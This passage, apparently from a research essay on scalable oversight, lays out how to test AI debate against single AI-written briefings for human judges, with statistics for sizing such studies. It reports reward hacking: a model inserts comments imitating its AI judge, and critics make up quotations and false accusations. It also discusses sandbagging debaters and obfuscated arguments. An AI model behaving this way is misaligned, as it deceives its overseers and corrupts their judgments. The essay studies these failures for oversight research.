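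An author can also become untrustworthy without anyone intending it. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one model solved mathematics problems alone and earned rewards when a weaker AI judge approved. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by the time training was 30% complete, it did this about 90% of the time.

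### How far one text can move its readers

The best evidence for the second step comes from research on online search. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve short results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. The other 1,600 or so also saw a 100-word summary of them, which GPT-4o had written under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

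The summary contained no new information, and the results it left out were on the same page, but people still shifted towards its position. The table shows the average shift on six-point scales, compared with people who saw no summary.

| What people rated | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
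| Views on policy | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Moving the summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top added 0.26 points to its effect on attitudes, but placement made no reliable difference to intentions or policy views. The summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who generally trusted AI.

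A slanted briefing, which looks balanced but favours one side, might have a smaller effect than the study's summary because it includes some of the other side's case, or a larger one because its readers don't see what it leaves out. The typical participant finished the whole study in under five minutes, so a judge who reads carefully may be harder to sway. Still, the summary had an effect even though the other side's evidence was on the page. Perhaps somebody has to point out the omission, as an opponent would.

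### Whether the opponent notices

An opponent in a debate can only supply what it knows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more alike than those of different people. A second copy of a model can't fill gaps in the first copy's knowledge, but it probably knows any fact the first deliberately hid. Debate between copies should therefore protect the judge better against dishonesty than against ignorance.

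The opponent must also try to win. Suppose a model that is secretly biased towards free buses plays both debaters. It could argue the "no" side badly, and the contest would still look fair to the judge. Training rewards each debater for winning, which is meant to prevent this. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by telling their problem-solver to give wrong answers. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the solver still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them.

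Some deceptions are hard for even a willing opponent to expose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which the opponent can only guess where the flaw is. For example, a forecast of the savings from free buses might rest on 200 assumptions, each slightly too optimistic. The opponent may know that the total is too high but have no single mistake to show the judge. A missing fact is much easier to point out, so the case for debate is stronger against omissions than against obfuscated arguments.

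### Whether the judge believes the correction

A correction only helps if the judge checks it. In the two pairs of models where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, judges checked far fewer claims once a critic joined, and summarised the critic's disagreement as one more opinion. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges tested what the critic said. Their rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. However, the critics in the first two pairs were also no better than their judges at spotting errors, so the judges' habits may not fully explain the difference.

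Knowing the truth and getting a judge to accept it are different skills. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic in both. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspected that this was because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

An opponent's correction doesn't work on every judge, and a debate can even strengthen a mistaken belief, because one debater always argues for it. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start with either a correct or a mistaken view of a subject. Among judges given the mistaken view, accuracy after a debate fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These judges may partly have been obeying the instruction to hold a view, and the people in the same project improved after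 debate.

### Debaters can exploit the judge too

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks work when the other side is present. They published their main hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about a short detective story, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debates used four stories and had six speeches each. In most of them, the researchers had rewritten one debater's later speeches to use one of four tricks:

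- anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to whatever they hear first
- jargon
- logical fallacies
- verbosity

The tricks helped the culprit's accuser in half of these debates and the other debater in the rest. On average, they moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but any one of them could be due to chance. The 8.6 points convert roughly to 0.2 standard deviations, close to the shift in attitudes that the search summaries produced.

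That similarity doesn't show that an opponent is useless, because the opponents in this study couldn't react. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so no opponent pointed out a false dilemma or a meaningless term. They also kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI models and put none off. This probably made the tricks look stronger than a typical attempt, although a debater trained to win would select its best tricks similarly. The verbose version also included an extra supporting reason, which may account for some of its effect.

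Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say which side was using a trick. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers. Recognising the trick may have protected them. But readers were asked about the trick after they gave their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. The gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the stories rather than an advantage to speaking first.

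Debaters can learn to exploit a judge during training without anyone designing the tricks. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic learned to make up quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the question. The judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, even though the solver also used capital letters and accusations.

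*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why even a good judge may be vulnerable. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards those questions. The post proposes letting one debater overrule a small share of the judge's answers, so that the other wins only with an argument that still holds when a few of those answers are wrong. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no known answers, and on matters of value such a rate may not exist.

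Even so, a critic seems to reduce the damage in the cases researchers have measured. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% alone. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, had an author produce several answers and kept those the judge liked best. This made the author more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic removed the effect. Neither experiment used human judges or questions of value.

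### Putting dishonesty into the experiment

To test the argument on the bus question, an experimenter can run each format with honest authors and again with someone trying to mislead. The briefing needs a fair version and two slanted ones, one in each direction. The debate needs one version with two honest debaters and two in which one debater misleads. The invented results below show the share of judges who choose free buses.

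| Format | Nobody misleads | Someone misleads in favour of free buses | Someone misleads in favour of the fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 50% | 60% | 42% |
| Debate | 52% | 55% | 50% |

Reversing the slant moves verdicts by 18 points with the briefing and 5 with the debate, so debate protects judges better here. (The 8.6 points in the detective study is half of a swing like this.) The comparison doesn't need a right answer, because it only measures how much the misleading author influences verdicts.

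An honest debater is already one-sided, so the experimenter has to define what counts as misleading. A workable list includes hiding a fact the argument depends on, quoting out of context and giving a figure the source doesn't support. Saying that everyone should pay their share never counts as misleading. The slanted briefing and the misleading debater should use the same tricks and get the same number of drafts. The opponent must write its replies after seeing the trick, and the experimenter shouldn't discard debates in which the trick failed. Afterwards, the experimenter should tell the judges what was misleading.

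A debate in which both debaters have the same hidden preference is also worth running. If debate protects judges only when the opponent is honest, it won't help much against a developer whose only model is biased.

A small swing doesn't prove that a format is good, because a judge who learns nothing from a text is also hard to mislead. The experimenter can check for this by changing a real fact, such as whether the state has guaranteed to replace the lost fares, and including the new information in both formats. Verdicts should shift more with the change in fact than with the tricks.

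### Scoring how well honesty pays

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) explain why a test that uses only honest authors can mislead. In open consultancy, a judge who simply believes the adviser will look accurate if the adviser usually picks the right answer, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did more than 90% of the time in a trial with school mathematics. But that judge has no protection against a dishonest adviser. Similarly, a briefing might do well in an experiment only because today's models usually write fair ones.

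Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares how strongly the judge believes the adviser when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one:

agent score difference = log(belief when arguing for the truth) − log(belief when arguing for the falsehood)

If the judge gives the adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive score means the adviser does better by being honest. A judge who believes everything produces a score of zero.

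Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version of the score with a maximum of 2.

| Procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

When the judge has no help, the score measures how far it already favours the true answer. This score was high because the judge could solve many of the problems alone, and debate improved on it only slightly. Consultancy was far worse than a single argument, apparently because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead it.

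The bus question has no true answer to argue for. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that researchers could give each answer a value instead of calling it right or wrong, but somebody would then have to decide how valuable free buses are, which is the original question. It makes more sense to vary the author's honesty. The author favours the same side in both runs, but argues or writes honestly in one and misleads in the other. The score is support for that side after the honest run minus support after the misleading one.

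In the invented results above, an author who favours free buses gets 50% support from a fair briefing and 60% from a slanted one, for a score of −10 points. An author who favours the fare scores −8, so the briefing averages −9. The debate's scores are −3 and −2, an average of −2.5. These averages are half the swings with the sign reversed, but they show more clearly what an author could gain by misleading. A debate could also score above zero if the opponent exposes a trick and judges turn against the side that used it, whereas readers of a briefing can punish a slant only if they spot it themselves.

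Both the original score and this version depend on models that mislead when told to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might be more skilful at it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also recommend looking at the worst scores as well as the average, since a format that usually exposes dishonesty could still fail badly on a few questions.

### A reviewer or a second briefing

A second model could review the briefing for less than the cost of a full debate. This is a serious alternative to debate, because AI judges got nearly all of debate's benefit from a critic's first message. But the review's usefulness depends heavily on who receives it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents that solve mathematics problems. They found that a reviewer could spot errors well without improving the final answers, because the solver didn't act on the criticism.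 Making the solver acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy, and putting the reviewer's advice directly into the solver's working material helped only partly. Unlike these solvers, a dishonest author has a reason to resist correction, so the judge should see the review alongside the briefing.

A fixed reviewer may also stop working if the author keeps learning. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse.

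The other option is to have two authors write balanced briefings independently. If one mentions Kansas City and the other doesn't, the judge can see that something is missing. How much this helps depends on whether the authors tend to leave out the same things. If each omits an important argument with probability *p*, and the correlation between their omissions is *ρ*, then

probability that both omit it = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

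With *p* = 0.2, both briefings omit it 4% of the time if their omissions are unrelated, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if they always make the same omissions, in which case the second briefing adds nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among AI judges. On one benchmark, predictions of the accuracy of identical judges' majority votes were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they treated the judges' errors as independent, and by 0.8 points when they allowed for correlation. Two briefings should therefore come from different developers' models, preferably working from separate searches.

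Both options can turn into debate as the experimenter adds features. The second model's role determines what the experiment is testing.

| What the second model does | What the judge gets |
|---|---|
| Corrects the briefing before the judge sees it | A balanced briefing |
| Writes its own balanced text without seeing the first | Duplicate briefings |
| Adds notes on errors and omissions, with nothing to gain from the verdict | A reviewed briefing |
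| Argues for the opposite answer without seeing the first text | Half of a double consultancy, if the first text argues for a side |
| Attacks the first text and gains if the judge rejects it | A debate in all but name |

A second model that is called a reviewer can still act as an opponent. Kenton and colleagues told one critic to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and criticising only serious flaws, and told another to make the strongest case against the solver. They rewarded both for getting the judge to reject the solution, and both ended up equally combative. The reward therefore determines which role the second model takes in an experiment that involves training, while its instructions determine the role if the experimenter only prompts the models.

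## Matching the conditions, choosing measures and sizing the study

Even when every AI system in an experiment has a clear role, the debate may differ from the briefing in ways unrelated to the contest. It might be longer, for example, or draw on better sources. An experimenter who overlooks such a difference may mistake its effect for an effect of debate.

### What should be the same in every arm

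The same AI model should write the debates and the briefings, because otherwise the experiment partly compares two models. But using one model for both debaters doesn't make them equally strong. In 2025 experiments on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured. If the model leans towards free buses, the "yes" side may have an advantage in every debate. The experimenter can ask the model for its own view beforehand and repeat some of the debates with a model that leans the other way.

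The debaters and the briefing's author should also have the same sources. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared three search systems and gave each of them the same 47 documents on a topic (18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral). Otherwise, one system might have done better simply because it had better documents. If the experimenter also wants to know whether debaters look harder for evidence, the debaters and the briefing's author can all search the web, with the same tools and limits.

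Longer messages can make one side seem more skilled at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and elite competitive debaters try to change people's minds about British policies in text conversations. Even after the debaters had coaching, the AI systems moved opinions 4.1 percentage points further. But the AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters before coaching. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words a message and to human writing speed, its lead fell to zero. They changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

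A 1,200-word debate therefore needs a briefing of about 1,200 words. Any repetition in the debate is a drawback of the format itself, so the experimenter shouldn't compensate for it.

Reading time needs similar care, because a judge who spends longer on one text may learn more from it whatever its format. Liu and colleagues made judges spend a minimum time on each speech and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. A minimum time works well for both formats, but excluding fast readers is risky. If more people skim the debate than the briefing, removing them leaves the debate with a more careful group of judges and makes it look better than it is, so the main analysis should include fast readers.

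Computing effort is easier to overlook. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), three AI agents answered questions, read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds. On tasks with room for improvement, this beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points. But choosing the most common of nine independent answers worked as well or better. The debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. These agents were cooperating to find an answer, not competing to persuade a judge, so the result may not apply to competitive debate. Still, *PACE* (2026) lists several other recent studies in which the advantage of using multiple agents shrank or disappeared when a single model was allowed as much computation.

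The briefing's author should therefore get as much computing power as the two debaters combined, to use for extra drafts and fact-checking. The experimenter should also check that the debaters can read everything they receive. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts sometimes exceeded a model's input limit without producing an error message. Fixing this turned a 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie.

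### Whether judges can ask questions

Judges should be able to ask questions in both formats or in neither, because conversation can change minds by itself. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with an AI system was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Giving everyone the same chance to ask questions may still have unequal effects, because people choose what to ask. Sharma and colleagues had 115 people research a controversial topic, such as student debt relief, with either ordinary web search or a chatbot that used GPT-4. On average, the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the percentage that went against it by 1.5 points with web search and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbots. This was in 2024, when searching by chatbot was new to many people, and their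 habits may have changed since. The chatbots didn't make people's essays more one-sided or strengthen their existing views.

One-sided questions could matter less in a debate than with a briefing. If a judge asks only about savings for riders, the "yes" side will answer and the "no" side can then object. A briefing's author would probably just answer the question. It is simplest to leave judges' questions out of the main comparison and test them separately.

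### When the debate contains something the briefing lacks

Suppose the debaters mention that Kansas City ended its free-bus programme, and the briefing doesn't. If judges do better with the debate, that one fact may be the reason. The experimenter could add it to the briefing, but finding facts that a single author misses is one of debate's main purposes. Matching the content would remove part of what the experiment is meant to test.

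The solution is to use two briefings. The author writes the independent briefing from the sources, without seeing any debate, and later rewrites a debate transcript as the content-matched briefing. One person lists the points in the transcript, including the replies, and another checks that the rewrite contains all of them and nothing else. The rewrite leaves out the debate's repetition, so the author can use the spare words to explain the same points more fully.

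The difference between debate and the independent briefing then splits into two parts:

debate − independent = (debate − content-matched) + (content-matched − independent)

The score difference between the debate and the content-matched briefing estimates the effect of the contest, and the difference between the two briefings estimates the effect of the different content. If judges average 70 points on a test with the debate, 68 with the content-matched briefing and 62 with the independent one, the contest accounts for 2 of the 8 points that debate gains over the independent briefing, and the content accounts for the other 6.

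| Result | Likely explanation | What to give future judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and content-matched briefing equal, both better than independent briefing | Debaters found better material, but judges didn't need to see them argue | A neutral rewrite of a debate |
| Debate better than both briefings, which are equal | The contest helped judges use the material | The debate |
| Debate best, content-matched briefing second, independent briefing last | The material and the contest both helped | The debate |
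| Content-matched briefing better than the other two, which are equal | Debaters found better material, but the contest made it harder to use | A neutral rewrite of a debate |
| Independent briefing better than the other two, which are equal | The debaters left out useful material | The independent briefing |
| All three equal | Neither the contest nor its material made a difference | Whichever costs least, probably the independent briefing |

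Even a perfect rewrite can leave readers with a different impression. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that changing one detail in a description also changes what people assume about the rest. For example, calling a country a democracy affects where people think it is. Similarly, judges who watch two AI systems argue may assume that the evidence is evenly divided, while judges who read the rewrite may not. Any effect of this assumption counts as part of the contest's effect, although it doesn't come from the arguments themselves.

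Teaching offers another precedent for a content-matched comparison. Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017), in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, analysed an experiment in which 40 students, working in pairs, watched videos about diffusion. Some videos showed a tutor teaching a student, and others showed the same tutors explaining the same concepts alone with the same materials. Students who watched the dialogues did better on questions about unfamiliar situations. But the videos were unscripted, so the dialogues also contained the student's questions and mistakes, which may themselves have helped. *Failure to replicate using dialogue videos in learning* (2018) found no significant difference when researchers repeated the comparison in a real biology course.

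### Measures that don't need a right answer

As with the chatbot that always disagreed with people, a change of mind doesn't show that someone has decided well. In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), people watched AI-generated debates presented as Japanese rap battles of about 90 seconds, and changed their position in 52.5% of cases. They may have changed their minds because they learned something important or only because they enjoyed one rapper's performance more.

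Several other measures are more informative, but each may favour one format.

| Measure | Format it may favour | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about the issue | Briefing | It can cover more facts in the same number of words |
| Ability to state the other side's case | Debate | Judges have just read an advocate's version of it |
| Calibration | Debate | Seeing every claim challenged may reduce overconfidence |
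| Stability when asked again later | Whichever changed fewer minds | People who ignored the text have no new opinion to lose |
| Sensitivity to speaking order and debater skill | Briefing | Neither side can have a weaker advocate |
| Perceived fairness | Debate | People tend to like adversarial procedures, whether or not they help |
| Time to reach a verdict | Briefing | Judges don't have to follow an exchange |

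The choice of factual questions can decide the result, since questions about the points the debaters disputed would favour the debate and questions drawn from the briefing's outline would favour the briefing. It is best to write the questions from the sources before either text exists.

To test whether judges understand the other side, the experimenter can take the text away and ask them to write the best case for the option they rejected. Supporters of that option, who aren't told which format the judge read, then say whether the case is a fair statement of their view. Counting the arguments judges can identify is quicker, but a weak argument counts as much as a strong one. The rap-battle study used this kind of count, and the number of opinions and points people could identify nearly doubled after viewing.

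Calibration makes sense only for the factual questions, since nobody can check whether a judge was right to be 70% sure that buses should be free. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of all judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100, so confidence was of some use in deciding which judgments to trust. Raising the threshold to 85 improved accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgments. An experimenter should report how accuracy varies with confidence as well as average confidence, because a format that makes everyone less sure can improve average calibration without helping judges recognise which of their answers are doubtful.

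Some of a change in opinion normally fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The retest is most informative for judges who changed their minds, because it shows whether they still hold the new view once the text is no longer fresh. People may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, a problem discussed in *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021). The later survey can reduce this problem by asking about buses among several other subjects and not mentioning the experiment.

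Speaking order matters, but not always in the same direction. Liu and colleagues' judges did better when the debater with the right answer spoke first, while Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that taking turns favoured the second debater. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong AI agent working with two weaker ones had 21 points more influence on the group's answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last. Since nobody can predict the direction, the experimenter should show each order to half the judges and compare their verdicts. To test debater skill, the experimenter can pair a strong model with a weak one, then swap their sides. The larger the change in the verdicts, the more they depend on who argued rather than on the merits of free buses. A briefing has only one author, who can slant it, so the experimenter should report these results beside those from the honest and slanted briefings.

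To measure fairness, Sharma and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that a system was biased against their own attitude, and how far they agreed that it was biased towards it. An experimenter should report the answers separately for people who initially supported free buses and those who opposed them, because an average across both groups could hide strong complaints from one side.

Time is easy to record, but a longer session may reflect careful thought or a confusing text. Time is therefore most useful for comparing formats that do equally well on the other measures. Rahman and colleagues reported an average of about 11 minutes a task, in sessions where judges could also ask questions.

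With this many measures, some differences will appear by chance. If seven measures were independent and the formats were equal on all of them, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The experimenter should name one main measure in advance and correct the tests on the others for multiple comparisons. Carro and colleagues used the Holm method in 2026. With six other measures, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 6, the next with 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

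### How many judgments it takes to see a difference

The size of the study depends on the smallest difference the experimenter wants to detect. A common standard is 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding it. Another is a two-sided 5% test, which will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time when there is none. For two percentages *p*₁ and *p*₂, written as decimals, the number of independent judgments in each arm is

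*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Their sum squared is about 7.85.

Arnesen and colleagues measured 77% accuracy with debate and 68% with single consultancy. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs

7.85 × (0.177 + 0.218) ÷ 0.09² ≈ 380 judgments per arm

To tell debate's 77% from the 75% they measured with double consultancy takes

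7.85 × (0.177 + 0.188) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 7,150 judgments per arm

The difference is about a fifth as large, but the formula squares it, so the study has to be about 19 times as big. This is a practical reason researchers find it easier to show that debate beats consultancy than that it beats something closer to a briefing.

For a measure with an average score, such as a test of knowledge, the formula is simpler:

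*n* = 2 × 7.85 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations, and detecting a *d* of 0.1 takes about 1,570 judgments per arm. Carro and colleagues planned their 2026 experiments to detect a medium-sized effect, which they calculated would take 200 people across ten groups. They recruited more than twice that many, but the difference between a good briefing and a debate could easily be much smaller than a medium-sized effect.

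### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show equality

The same experiments by Carro and colleagues show how little can be concluded from a non-significant result. Judges' accuracy on the debated question and on a related one differed by only 0.8 percentage points (p ≈ 1), which the researchers took as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the confidence interval ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the data were also consistent with a large difference in either direction.

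Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean that there is no important difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one. *Making 'null effects' informative* adds that no statistical test can confirm a difference of exactly zero. An experimenter can still show that any difference is too small to matter, but this requires a margin, the smallest difference worth acting on.

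*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method. With a margin of 5 percentage points, researchers test whether the data rule out debate being worse by 5 points or more, and separately whether they rule out debate being better by 5 points or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the two formats are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

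Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* give the number of people per arm as

*n* = 2 × *f* × π × (100 − π) ÷ *d*²

where π is the percentage expected in both arms and *d* is the margin in percentage points. For 80% power, *f* is (1.645 + 1.282)², or about 8.56. With accuracy of 76% in both arms and a margin of 5 points,

*n* = 2 × 8.56 × 76 × 24 ÷ 25 ≈ 1,250

A worked example from UC Davis Health with a success rate of 85% and a margin of 10 points gives a sample size of 219 per arm, which matches the formula. The epiR function *Sample size for a parallel equivalence or equality trial, binary outcome*, written for the statistics language R, can do both kinds of calculation.

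With 1,250 judgments in each arm and an observed difference of 1 point, the 90% interval would run from about −1.8 to 3.8, which is inside the margin. But the formula assumes the two formats are exactly equal. If debate is really 2 points better, the chance of showing equivalence falls from 80% to about 54%.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 7,150 judgments per arm, an observed difference of 2 points would be significant, with a 90% interval of about 0.8 to 3.2 points. Debate would probably be better, but by less than the experimenter had decided was worth acting on.

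The margin should depend on the decision the experiment will inform. Researchers who study back pain use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because patients start to say they feel slightly better at roughly that much improvement. When earlier work offers no such guide, researchers sometimes use a convention. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* uses 0.1 standard deviations for this reason. Either way, the experimenter should set the margin before seeing the data.

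Two formats can have the same average and still lead to different decisions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared groups of six AI agents that debated with groups in which each agent gave a monologue without seeing the others'. For five of the six models tested, the average number of agents who finally supported a position was equivalent to within half an agent across the two formats. But individual groups differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. The rerun was useful because it showed how much results vary when the format stays the same.

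### Several judgments from one person

All these numbers assume independent judgments. If one person gives eight verdicts, they will tend to resemble each other, because the person may be unusually careful or unusually trusting. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. The experimenter multiplies the number of independent judgments by the design effect. Most of these correlations lie between 0 and 0.20.

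The judges in Rahman and colleagues' 448 debate sessions completed an average of 8.8 debates each. If the correlation between results from the same judge was 0.1, the design effect was 1.78, and the 448 sessions carried about as much information as 252 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, they were equivalent to about 175. The researchers allowed for this by including a separate term for each person in their statistical models.

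Collecting several judgments from each person can still save money. At a correlation of 0.1, telling 77% from 68% takes about 680 judgments instead of 380, but 77 people could provide them. If each person judges in both arms, individual differences partly cancel out and the experimenter may need even fewer people. Repeated judging works only with many separate questions, because someone who has decided about free buses after reading a debate can't decide again from scratch after reading a briefing.

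The same correction applies to judges who read the same text. If 1,000 people read one debate, the experimenter learns a lot about that debate but little about debates in general, because that one might have gone unusually well. A good study therefore needs several debates and several briefings on each question.

### A complete design for the free-bus question

The debate and the briefing both address the question "Should New York City make its buses free, with public money replacing the lost fares?" The main measure is the number of correct answers to 20 factual questions, because it is the easiest to score fairly. Someone who will not write any of the texts prepares the questions from the sources, half on points that support free buses and half on points against them. For example, one question could be whether Oklahoma City's 71% rise in ridership was on buses.

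| Arm | Judges | What each judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 600 | One of ten debates |
| Independent briefing | 600 | One of ten briefings written without sight of any debate |
| Content-matched briefing | 600 | A neutral rewrite of one of the ten debates |
| Unequal debate | 400 | One of ten debates between a strong model and a weak one |
| Unrelated text | 300 | An article on another subject |

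One AI model writes every text except the weak side of the unequal debates, working from a fixed set of documents. Each debate has three rounds. In each round, each side writes 200 words without seeing what the other is writing, so the experimenter can show either side first without changing the text. The briefings match the debates' total length of 1,200 words and come in two versions, one for each order of the two sides. Each independent briefing gets the same computing budget as a pair of debaters. The experimenter checks and freezes these briefings before running any debates, then publishes the analysis plan before recruiting judges.

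For the judges, the study runs as follows:

1. A week before the experiment, they give their opinion on free buses from 0 to 100, in a survey that also covers other local issues.
2. A computer assigns them to arms at random, keeping the proportions of supporters, opponents and undecided people equal in every arm.
3. They learn that they will have to explain their verdict. They then read the text in 200-word pages and spend at least 30 seconds on each.
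4. They answer yes or no, give their opinion from 0 to 100 again, and explain it in a few sentences.
5. The text disappears. They answer the 20 factual questions, state their confidence in each answer, and write the best case for the option they rejected. A small bonus for each correct answer encourages effort.
6. They rate how fair the text was. The computer has recorded how long they took.
7. A month later, they give their opinion on free buses again, in another survey on several subjects.

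Each session would take about 25 minutes. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, 2,500 judges would cost about $19,000, before bonuses, fees and the other two surveys.

The figure of 600 comes from the equivalence formula. Suppose one question out of 20 is the smallest difference worth acting on, and a pilot shows that scores have a standard deviation of 4 questions. The margin is then 0.25 standard deviations. For average scores, the number of independent judges per arm is

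*n* = 2 × 8.56 ÷ 0.25² ≈ 274

Each text has 60 readers. If the correlation between readers of the same text is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 0.02 × 59 = 2.18, which raises the required sample from 274 judges to about 600. With 20 texts in each arm, 380 judges would be enough, so the experimenter should produce more texts if checking them costs less than recruiting the extra judges.

The study will be less precise on some other measures. It will have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference in verdicts between the two speaking orders of the debate. In the unequal debates, it will have the same chance of detecting a change in verdicts of about 19 points when the models swap sides.

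Suppose the three main arms produce these invented results:

| Measure | Independent briefing | Content-matched briefing | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| Cases for the rejected option that its supporters accept | 41% | 47% | 52% |
| Difference in verdicts between the two orders | 3 points | 4 points | 12 points |
| Average reading time | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |

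Judges answer 1.2 more factual questions correctly after a debate than after the independent briefing, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.9. Debate and the content-matched briefing are equivalent, because the 90% interval for their difference, about −0.7 to 0.5, is within the margin of one question. The debaters therefore seem to have found useful material that the independent briefings left out, and judges learned it about as well from a neutral rewrite.

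The debate's 12-point order effect (95% interval about 4 to 20) is probably real, and it is a reason for caution about giving council members a single debate. But the study is too small to show that this effect is larger than the 4-point order effect in the content-matched briefing.

Debate's 5-point lead over the content-matched briefing in stating the other side's case is inconclusive. Its 90% interval runs from about −2 to 12, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence within 5 points. If the city cares most about whether council members understand their opponents, it needs a larger study, with more debates as well as more judges. With ten texts and a correlation of 0.02, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as 10 ÷ 0.02 = 500 independent ones. Showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 1,710 independent judges when the percentages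 are near 50%, so the next study would need at least 35 debates.
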